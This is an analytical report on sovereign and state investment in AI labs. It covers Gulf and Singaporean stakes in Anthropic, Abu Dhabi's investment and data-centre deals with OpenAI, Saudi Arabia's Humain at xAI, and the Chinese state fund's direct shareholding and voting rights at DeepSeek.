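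Anthropic had lobbied against building large AI data centres in the Gulf. Amodei argued that a government with enough advanced chips on its territory could use them to gain military advantage or pressure democracies. He had wanted the US government to forbid such projects for all labs, because otherwise they would compete by offering Gulf governments more and more. It did not, and other labs went ahead. Amodei concluded that Anthropic was already at a disadvantage and could partly offset this by accepting Gulf money while still refusing to put its data centres there.

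Amodei judged a purely financial stake tolerable because a shareholder without special rights receives a return but cannot run, copy or switch off a model. A government that hosts a large data centre, by contrast, has some physical power over it, regardless of the contract. US law makes a similar distinction by leaving small passive stakes outside CFIUS's powers.

He conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside, though he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected that investors who might join later rounds would gain some soft power over the company. He thought the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic made concessions. He proposed finding out how much it could raise without concessions and refusing if investors asked for any.

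That answer is the weakest part of the case. It relies on the company's resolve when it most needs money, and Amodei had just described competition pushing Anthropic into something it had opposed. The argument that a rival will do it anyway could justify a data centre in Abu Dhabi as easily as it justified the investment. However, he told his staff about the risk in advance, which gave them a standard to hold him to.

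### State investors in the 2025 and 2026 rounds

QIA invested two months after the memo. The table shows where each state investor is known to have bought shares.

| Date | Deal | State investors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $884 million of FTX's shares | A Mubadala company (about $500 million) |
| September 2025 | $13 billion round at $183 billion | QIA and Singapore's GIC |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round at $380 billion | GIC and MGX among the leaders, with QIA and Singapore's Temasek |
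| May 2026 | $65 billion round at $965 billion | GIC as co-lead, with MGX and Temasek, and reportedly QIA |
| November 2026 | Public offering at $83 a share | Reportedly MGX |

Qatar's participation in the May round is less certain than the others'. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part, but Anthropic's announcement did not name it. QIA may have invested too little to be included, since Anthropic listed only "significant investors".

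Singapore has had a more prominent role than any Gulf state, because GIC helped lead both 2026 rounds. GIC may also have invested before the memo. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GIC's early investment was worth about 15 times its cost after the listing, when Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.5 trillion. Shares bought in September 2025, at a $183 billion valuation, could have risen at most about eightfold by then. A purchase at around the March 2025 valuation would fit the reported gain, after allowing for the shares Anthropic issued later.

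No published figures show how much these state investors put into any of the funding rounds, but the May round allows an estimate. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion to it, and Anthropic named 31 other investors. If those 31 had shared the remaining $50 billion equally, each would have put in about $1.6 billion, and GIC, MGX and Temasek would together have supplied about $5 billion, or 7% of the round. Leading investors usually put in more than the average, so this is only a rough guide.

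### What the prospectus gives an outside shareholder

Anthropic's board has seven directors. Under the company's new charter, according to Zinner, shareholders elect three of them in a general vote, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Even if every state fund, pension fund and private investor voted together, their 49.9% of the general vote would not win them any of the three seats.

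Outside investors don't control all of the 49.9%. Two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits give Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders. The prospectus also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", a status for which Nasdaq waives some of its rules on independent directors.

A state fund has no direct way to influence the trust either. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board, and they can renew one another's annual terms without limit. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

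The trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree, through a class of stock that gives employees votes on certain matters. He adds that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Until then, a state that wants something from Anthropic has to persuade the seven founders, because its shares give it almost no power to force them.

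The same structure weakens shareholders who might object to a deal with a state. If the founders decided to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a Canadian pension fund could not vote them out. The 50.1% vote protects Anthropic against pressure from foreign governments only as long as the founders want to resist it.

Shareholders have some legal protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like AMP, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to weigh that purpose alongside profit, but in a listed company the plaintiffs must own shares worth at least $2 million. Any of the state funds could probably meet that threshold, but a court would be unlikely to overturn an ordinary business decision.

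Any state fund that signed the investors' rights agreement may also have registration rights, which let an investor require the company to register the investor's shares for public sale. Registration rights usually remain in force after a listing, unlike rights to receive information and to join later funding rounds.

A state could hold a very large stake in a company without being named in its prospectus, because the threshold for naming shareholders is 5%. Based on share counts reported by MarketWatch, 5% of Anthropic's Class A stock is about 386 million shares, worth $32 billion at the offering price.

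MGX's stake was worth more than $20 billion at the first day's closing price, so it must have included at least 206 million shares, or about 1.5% of the company.

### The charge of hypocrisy

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". In the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) replied that Anthropic was partly owned by Abu Dhabi, which he called a repressive dictatorship. In the policy paper, Anthropic condemned the Chinese Communist Party for using AI to censor speech and persecute dissidents but did not mention its own Emirati shareholder. Biddle concluded that Anthropic was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

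Biddle also wrote that the company seldom acknowledges this ownership in public. That is partly unfair, since Anthropic had named MGX in its funding announcement nine days earlier. But MGX appeared there in an alphabetical list of 18 investors, with no mention that the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. A paper about which governments should benefit from AI was a natural place to mention the investment.

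Amodei had anticipated the charge in the 2025 memo. He thought one could consistently argue for a rule that would bind everyone but decline to follow it alone if it failed. Similarly, people who favour higher taxes do not usually send the government extra money. The comparison works only if acting alone would achieve little, which is probably true of a lab refusing Gulf money. Even MGX's $20 billion gain would add less than 1.5% to the $1.5 trillion that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

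Biddle's criticism still weakens the distinction between money and chips, because MGX can use its profits from Anthropic to buy chips and data centres, including for its founding partner G42. Anthropic would then be helping an authoritarian government pay for the technology it wants to keep from such governments, even though it would not be supplying that technology itself.

Amodei also justified the exception by the need for capital, but that need looks smaller in hindsight. QIA was one of about twenty investors named in the September 2025 round. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May, and private investors were eager to buy. Anthropic could probably have raised nearly as much without Gulf states. Amodei couldn't have known that in July 2025, but the company kept accepting their money after its position improved.

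Refusing one state's money has also become harder to do meaningfully. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Semafor notes that Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain had invested in xAI. The Saudi state may therefore profit slightly from Anthropic's rent, although Anthropic once refused it as a shareholder.

### Whether the need for money creates dependence

An investor without votes can still have influence if the company expects to need more money from it. The company might drop a criticism or agree to a local project without the investor ever making a threat. Amodei conceded that investors could have this kind of soft power, which would not appear in a prospectus.

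A state investor's leverage over a lab should be strongest when the lab is short of money and has few other sources. Anthropic was closer to that position in July 2025, when it wanted several times the $3.5 billion it had raised in March, than in May 2026, when GIC, MGX and Temasek were three of the 28 financial investors named in its funding round. If all three had withdrawn, the other 25 could probably have covered the gap at a slightly lower valuation.

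Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after costs. Added to the $131 billion it already held, that makes about $248 billion, three and a half times the commitments due within a year. A state fund's threat to stay out of the next round would have had little effect in November 2026.

The same $248 billion covers only about 28% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in total commitments, and the company has to fund the rest from revenue or new financing. One investor described its spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. If growth stalled and private investors lost interest, a state fund that could wait decades for a return might be one of the few willing buyers of new shares, which would give it much more influence than its votes alone would.

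Suppliers already have more of this kind of leverage than states do. After Google's purchase in the private sale, Anthropic can draw another $10 billion from Google only under certain conditions. Rijo reports that the notes Broadcom accepts in place of chip rent normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. A state fund with ordinary shares has no comparable way to raise Anthropic's costs.

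Anthropic's conduct gives only weak evidence of whether dependence on state investors has affected it. The new computing agreements it announced with the May round were all with American companies: Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. That is consistent with Amodei's promise to refuse other concessions, but it is weak evidence that he kept the promise unless a Gulf investor had asked for a data centre. The May policy paper doesn't criticise Abu Dhabi, which could reflect anxiety about the next round or just the paper's focus on China. Better evidence would be a case where Anthropic opposed something a state investor wanted, such as a licence to export chips to the UAE, and the investor still bought shares in the next round.

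### After the listing

Anthropic's listing in practice ended the 2024 exclusion of Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, because a listed company generally can't decide who buys its shares. The fund could now buy ordinary shares through a broker without asking Anthropic, and CFIUS would have no authority over a small passive purchase. Anthropic can still choose the buyers in a private sale, and all seven buyers in the one it held alongside the offering were technology companies.

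Listing also reduced the value of private information rights. Anthropic must publish quarterly accounts, so a state fund that used to receive them in confidence now gets them when everyone else does. A fund that still receives confidential information may be unable to trade legally until the information becomes public, which gives it a reason to give up those rights.

Existing shareholders sold very little in the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that they would supply about 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for roughly $2 billion. Most of the others have to wait, because lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that Anthropic may issue to employees and noteholders. MarketWatch gives the schedule:

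| Date | Shares coming off lock-up |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares are released after each later earnings report, and all can be sold within about a year of the listing. If the agreements release every holder's shares in proportion, a state fund could sell about a twelfth of its locked-up holding by 2 February and about a fifth after the annual results. MGX could normally sell any shares it bought in the offering immediately.

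A large holder that is free to sell can put a new kind of pressure on Anthropic, since heavy selling lowers the share price and makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money. MGX's minimum of 206 million shares is about a quarter of the 857 million traded on the first day. But selling that many quickly would also cost MGX much of its own gain, as Aschenbrenner's fund found with its listed shares in July.

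State funds that file 13F reports in the United States will have to include their listed Anthropic shares. The first reports to include them will cover holdings on 31 December 2026 and are due in mid-February 2027. They could show for the first time how much of the company some of these governments own.

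## Shares combined with data centres: OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and xAI in Saudi Arabia

Anthropic accepted Gulf investors but said it would not put its data centres in the Gulf. OpenAI and xAI have agreed to both Gulf investment and Gulf data centres. Through commercial contracts, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia can get computing power on their own territory and use the labs' models in their ministries and state companies, neither of which a small passive stake provides. US reviews of foreign investment normally don't cover these contracts.

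### OpenAI's round of November 2026

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise up to $30 billion. Investors in a large round usually propose terms, and a lead investor negotiates the price for the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had no lead investor and had set the price itself, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might invest up to $10 billion.

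AI shares then fell. By 25 October, OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, with Emirati investors and the American investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, a short Chinese summary of unnamed reports, put the new fundraising target at up to $20 billion, in two parts. It described the Emirati group, which included MGX, as the likely largest investor, with billions of dollars committed. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investing several hundred million dollars.

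Deutscher (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors wired the first $11 billion that day. Two investors told Reuters that MGX and SoftBank had taken part, but did not say how much either had paid. The claim that the Emiratis were the largest investor therefore rests on reports from before the money arrived.

If the group did invest "billions", it supplied at least $2 billion, or 18% of the first part, whereas MGX supplied at most about 7% of OpenAI's March round. Abu Dhabi probably mattered more to OpenAI in November, when the company had cut both its price and its target, than in March, when it raised eleven times as much. The shares still gave Abu Dhabi almost no formal power, since even $10 billion would have bought only 0.8% of the company.

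OpenAI will also need much more money later. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, so the first $11 billion would pay for less than 2% of that. OpenAI therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with a repeat investor.

### What Abu Dhabi signed four days earlier

On 2 November Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, in the emirate. The crown prince then watched local organisations sign four agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries the state news agency's account of the agreements.

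The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models in its operations and its investment and commercial decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, describes a multi-year deal that makes ADNOC the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier. Frontier is a product OpenAI sells to businesses for running AI agents, not early access to unreleased models.

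Abu Dhabi's government is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI models can read, so that they can check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each check to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that a pilot already handles food imports.

Mubadala will use the models to find investments and assess their risks. Mubadala co-founded MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI's rivals, so Mubadala's analysts may need to keep some confidential documents out of a system that OpenAI runs. Under the fourth agreement, which lasts five years, the G42 subsidiary Inception42 will help OpenAI sell to government bodies, businesses and schools across the UAE. Inception42 also signed the ADNOC and Mubadala deals.

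The government and ADNOC will run the models on chips inside the UAE. This lets them keep sensitive data in the country, which foreign governments often ask for, but it requires OpenAI to load the models' weights onto machines there. Emirati officials send the models questions and receive answers, as any customer does, without owning a copy of the weights. The state news agency's account doesn't mention a right to copy the weights or to use new models before their release.

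It doesn't mention any prices either. Abu Dhabi is both a customer and a shareholder in these deals, so it pays OpenAI for services as well as shares. Buying the services only to raise the value of its shares would make little financial sense. OpenAI's valuation was about 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion, a figure Deutscher takes from the Financial Times. At that ratio, a contract worth $100 million a year would add $2.5 billion to the company's value, of which an investor with 1% would gain $25 million.

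### Stargate UAE

The larger project is a data centre. In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on that campus. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. The other partners are Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco.

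G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the data centre. MGX's first fund also has a stake in Khazna, so the fund's investors can profit from both OpenAI and OpenAI's landlord.

| | Capacity | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | Built, but not yet in service |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | One-fifth built |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 4% built |

Headlines about completion can mislead. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings were finished, but Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them. The 300-megawatt total in MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) includes a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate.

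The food-import pilot was running on local chips in November, before commissioning of the campus began. OpenAI must therefore have been using other data centres in the country, so Abu Dhabi did not need Stargate UAE to get that service.

The cost is uncertain. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) puts the entire campus at about $30 billion, which seems far too low. OpenAI and its partners have put the cost of their US Stargate project at $500 billion for ten gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the one-gigawatt cluster would cost $50 billion with all its chips, and the full five gigawatts would cost $250 billion.

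The campus may also never take its planned form. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile site with smaller, hardened ones across a wider area, after Iran named it as a target. Khazna was nevertheless preparing the next phase in December. Hosting there exposes OpenAI to a risk that no shareholder agreement could cover, because it depends on the UAE's armed forces to protect the machines.

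Hosting the data centres gives the UAE physical control that a shareholder lacks. The state could cut off the electricity or seize the buildings, though it could not easily extract a working model from well-secured chips. OpenAI has leverage too, because it could stop providing the models that Emirati ministries had come to rely on. Each side would have more to lose from a dispute as it builds more.

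### Chip licences and investment in the United States

G42 can build data centres without American permission, but it needs US export licences to fill them with Nvidia's best chips. The US government used these licences to bargain for investment. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

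Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Commerce had issued the first licences under the agreement once the UAE had made plans to match the spending dollar for dollar. Those licences did not cover chips for G42. The following month Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions, and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance. Hancock reports that the first chips for the campus arrived in May 2026.

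This is the clearest case in Abu Dhabi of an investment made in return for access, because one of the governments announced the exchange. But the commitment is to invest in American data centres, so MGX's money for the US Stargate venture fits it much better than its shares in OpenAI do, although OpenAI may spend what it raises on American data centres. MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers with BlackRock is a more doubtful fit, since buying existing buildings changes who owns them without adding capacity.

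A matching rule also adds a cost to chip licences that an ordinary buyer would not face. If Abu Dhabi spends $30 billion at home, it must invest another $30 billion in the United States. The emirate owns what it buys with that second sum and may earn a good return, so the cost is what it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, rather than the full $30 billion.

### The Trump family's crypto company

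Some of the same Emirati officials have also done business with the president's family. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trumps founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, later the president's Middle East envoy. It issues USD1, a stablecoin that holders can redeem for a dollar.

In May 2025 Witkoff's son Zach, a co-founder, announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for its $2 billion investment in Binance. A stablecoin's issuer invests the dollars it receives for the tokens and earns interest on them. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year before costs, for as long as Binance held the tokens.

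The Wall Street Journal revealed the second transaction in January 2026, reporting that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. According to the newspaper, Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's 2025 inauguration, and $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities.

World Liberty defended the sale as good for the company. Its spokesman said neither the president nor Steve Witkoff had been involved, and that any claim of a connection to chip policy was false. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled such matters.

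The president's administration later granted chip licences to Tahnoon's company G42. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is the only public link between the licences and the crypto deals. The New York Times investigated the stablecoin deal and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other, though the 49% stake was not yet public at the time. OpenAI was not a party to either crypto deal.

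### xAI, Humain and Qatar

Saudi Arabia invested in xAI through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, PIF. Humain builds data centres itself, so it can hope to make money from a lab as a supplier as well as a shareholder. This makes its position closer to Amazon's at OpenAI than to MGX's.

In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced that they would develop a data centre of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok, xAI's model, across the country. In February 2026, Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Hancock counts this investment as part of xAI's $20 billion round, which would make it 15% of the round.

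Humain presented the investment as building on the November partnership. Neither OpenAI nor Abu Dhabi has published anything that ties their investment and data centre deals together as closely, though Humain's statement doesn't show that xAI would have refused the data centre without the money. If xAI rents computing power from Humain, some of the $3 billion could return to Saudi Arabia. The two sides have not published the contract, so its price, its length and any limits on the Saudi government's use of Grok are unknown.

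SpaceX then acquired xAI in a merger that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Humain, which had described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, became a shareholder in a company that mainly launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. At those prices, Humain's $3 billion equalled 1.2% of xAI before the merger and 0.24% of the combined company afterwards.

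Humain did well financially. SpaceX was expected to list in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, which would make Humain's stake worth about $4.2 billion, ignoring any new shares. Humain's influence as a shareholder, if it had any, probably shrank, but the data-centre and Grok agreements did not depend on the size of its stake. A state that cares about access therefore has good reason to secure it by contract rather than rely on its shares.

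Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, bought into xAI earlier, in December 2024, alongside the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding. Hancock calls them "foundational investors", but they joined in the Series C, a round that normally follows several others. QIA's shares would have converted into SpaceX shares, like other investors' shares. Neither Hancock nor Semafor mentions a Qatari data centre or a Grok agreement, so QIA's investment looks like an ordinary financial stake.

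### What ties each benefit to an investment

No published contract makes any of these benefits a condition of buying a lab's shares. The public evidence for a connection varies by case.

| Benefit | Evidence for the benefit | What ties it to an investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services for ADNOC, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi government | Announced | Timing only |
| Inception42's five-year agreement with OpenAI | Announced | Timing only |
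| Stargate UAE | Announced, with the first buildings complete | An announcement, but about investment in US data centres |
| Chip licences for the UAE | Announced | The same announcement, and Bloomberg's report of dollar-for-dollar matching |
| Saudi data centre and use of Grok | Announced | Humain's announcement that its stake built on the partnership |
| Any special access for Qatar at xAI | None | Nothing |

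The crypto deals are not in the table because they gave benefits to the president's family rather than to a state.

### The case for ordinary parallel deals

A sceptic can explain nearly all of this without a hidden bargain. Abu Dhabi has money to invest and a government that wants to use AI, so it is unsurprising that it deals with OpenAI in more than one way. The four agreements were in preparation long before the November round. According to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026. *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) reports that Altman had discussed cooperation with the UAE's president in September 2025. Signing ceremonies tend to wait for a chief executive's visit, which would explain why all four came on one day.

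Those dates make it less likely that OpenAI offered the agreements to rescue a difficult funding round. They are weaker evidence against a longer-running exchange, because MGX first bought OpenAI shares in October 2024, before any of the projects described here.

OpenAI also makes similar deals where no state investor is involved, so a country evidently doesn't need to own part of the company to host a data centre or become a large customer. In 2025 it announced a Stargate data centre in Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund buys only listed shares and so could not have invested in OpenAI. The same year, it agreed to provide ChatGPT to secondary schools in Estonia.

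Owning shares does not automatically bring access either. MGX has invested repeatedly in Anthropic, whose policy has been to keep its data centres out of the Gulf, and QIA invested in xAI, which has no known project in Qatar. A lab's willingness to build in a country seems to matter more than the size of that country's stake.

Abu Dhabi may still have the kind of soft power that Amodei expected investors to gain over Anthropic. Tahnoon chairs both MGX, the fund that buys the shares, and the company that builds the data centre. If OpenAI refused a project he wanted, he could make MGX less willing to invest in the next funding round without relying on a contract.

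The parallel-deals account still better explains the service agreements, which any large customer might have obtained. It is much weaker for chips, because the White House openly linked American approval to Emirati investment. Humain's case is in between, since the company bought its xAI shares soon after agreeing to work with xAI and described the purchase and the partnership as connected.

OpenAI's planned 2027 listing could provide better evidence, but perhaps not much. OpenAI could redact the prices in the contracts it files, as Anthropic did. It would have to disclose large transactions with any shareholder that owns more than 5%, but MGX probably owns less than that, so OpenAI might not have to describe its business with Abu Dhabi in any detail.

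## DeepSeek and the voting rights of China's state AI fund

In June 2026, China's state AI fund reportedly became the only outside investor with both a vote and the freedom to sell its shares in DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download and run. There is no public evidence that any Gulf fund has better shareholder rights than the private investors in the same lab.

### How DeepSeek came to take outside money

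Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it with High-Flyer's money for almost three years. He turned away outside investors even after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a stock market sell-off in January 2025. His costs have since grown. DeepSeek launched V4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in April 2026. It is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

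Liang strengthened his position before he accepted other investors. TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reports that he put new capital into the company in April. This raised his direct stake from about 1% to 34%, and with his indirect holdings he owned about 84%.

DeepSeek opened talks in mid-April, hoping to raise $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By 22 April, with Tencent and Alibaba negotiating, the valuation had passed $20 billion. By 6 May it was $45 billion, and in June the round closed at more than $50 billion. TNW attributes part of the rise to news that a state fund might lead the round. The news probably explains little of the rise, because the valuation had doubled before the news appeared and did not fall when the state fund turned out to be a small investor.

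### The Big Fund and the AI fund

The early reports named the wrong state fund. In May the Financial Times, followed by Bloomberg, reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", was in talks to lead the round. The fund has put more than $50 billion into China's chip industry since 2014. Before the round had closed, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment and that "The check came from the Chinese government."

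The state investor in DeepSeek's funding round was the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that this fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the Big Fund. The early reports were therefore close about where the money came from, but they greatly exaggerated the state's role. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion). The AI fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total.

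### One set of terms for the state fund, another for everyone else

The terms come from a single report that The Information published on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) summarises the report in Chinese. Commercial investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang runs and that owns the DeepSeek shares. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, invested 10 billion yuan this way, and the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion.

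| Term | Commercial investors | AI fund | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they hold their shares | Through Liang's partnership | Directly | Documented |
| Votes in DeepSeek | None | Yes | Reported |
| Lock-up | Five years | None | Reported |
| Financial information | Priority access | Unknown | Reported |
| Later rounds | Priority right to invest | Unknown | Reported |

July entries in China's company registry confirm how the investors hold their shares. They list two new shareholders, the partnership with 8.52% and the AI fund with 0.28% in its own name, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The entries do not cover votes or lock-ups, and 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms.

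The vote is still plausible, because Chinese law gives shareholders in a limited liability company votes in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles say otherwise. The AI fund apparently got an ordinary shareholder's rights, which were a privilege only because DeepSeek required everyone else to give them up.

### What a 0.28% vote is worth

DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. This suggests that it sold a 14.8% stake if the valuation includes the new money, or 12.9% if the new money brought the company's value to $57.4 billion. Both figures include Liang's own investment. According to the registry, outside investors got only 8.8%.

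The registry also provides a check on the valuation. If the AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for 0.28%, the company was worth roughly 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), including the new money. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimates 320 to 350 billion yuan from disclosures by listed companies that had invested indirectly. The 400 billion yuan that one source gave Jiang looks too high.

Under Chinese law, a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block a merger or a change to the company's articles. The AI fund had less than a hundredth of that. Liang controls the votes on the shares that Tencent and CATL paid for, because his company is the partnership's general partner. 虎嗅网 reports that he has 100% of the votes. That cannot be exactly right if the AI fund has any, but he may well control nearly all the others.

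A small state holding can carry real power if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. There is no report that the AI fund has a board seat or a veto at DeepSeek.

Direct ownership may help the fund more by giving it information than by giving it votes. Chinese company law lets shareholders inspect a company's financial reports and board resolutions. Tencent is a partner in Liang's partnership, not a shareholder of DeepSeek, so its access to such information depends on its contract. The Information reported that commercial investors would get financial information, but *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) found that investors in DeepSeek's next round received rather little information.

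### More state money, but no more votes

In that round, in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). State investors supplied 27% of the money, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan.

State ownership was evidently not enough to get a vote in DeepSeek. The other state investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the brokerage CITIC Securities, had to accept the commercial terms on voting. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that they joined a new partnership without votes. China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan for 7.65% of that partnership, eight times what the AI fund paid for its new shares.

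The AI fund probably bought directly again. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum on which shareholdings are based, rose by 3.471 million yuan. The new partnership took 3.439 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,000 yuan is 0.16% of the company, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would have bought at October's price. With its earlier shares, the AI fund would then hold about 0.4%.

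杨 reports that one state investor stayed out of the October round because its own rules did not let it invest through such a structure. This makes the AI fund's treatment look less like a political favour, because the fund may have had a similar rule and therefore needed direct shares to invest at all. Even so, DeepSeek made an exception for the AI fund that it did not make for the other investor.

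A listing could settle some of these questions, because the prospectus would have to describe the main shareholders' rights. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, which is also an investor, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports a target date of 2027. Chinese law would bar the AI fund from selling its shares for a year after the listing. The fund could still sell well before the June round's commercial investors, whose five-year ban on selling ends in 2031.

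### Moonshot AI and the retreat of foreign capital

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has state shareholders. It raised more than $3.9 billion in the first five months of 2026. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, names three new state investors: the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. The food-delivery company Meituan led the round through its venture arm. None of the three state investors is reported to have special voting rights.

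Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors also bring computing power, data and industrial connections. China Mobile, for example, could put Kimi into its telephone services and supply Moonshot with computing power from its cloud business. China Mobile now has stakes in both Moonshot and DeepSeek, much as MGX has stakes in rival American labs.

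The data firm PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, Lazarus reports. PitchBook attributes the increase to a decade of government policy. Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the state knows it cannot match Nvidia, so it invests in the sectors it can most readily reach, such as semiconductors and computing infrastructure.

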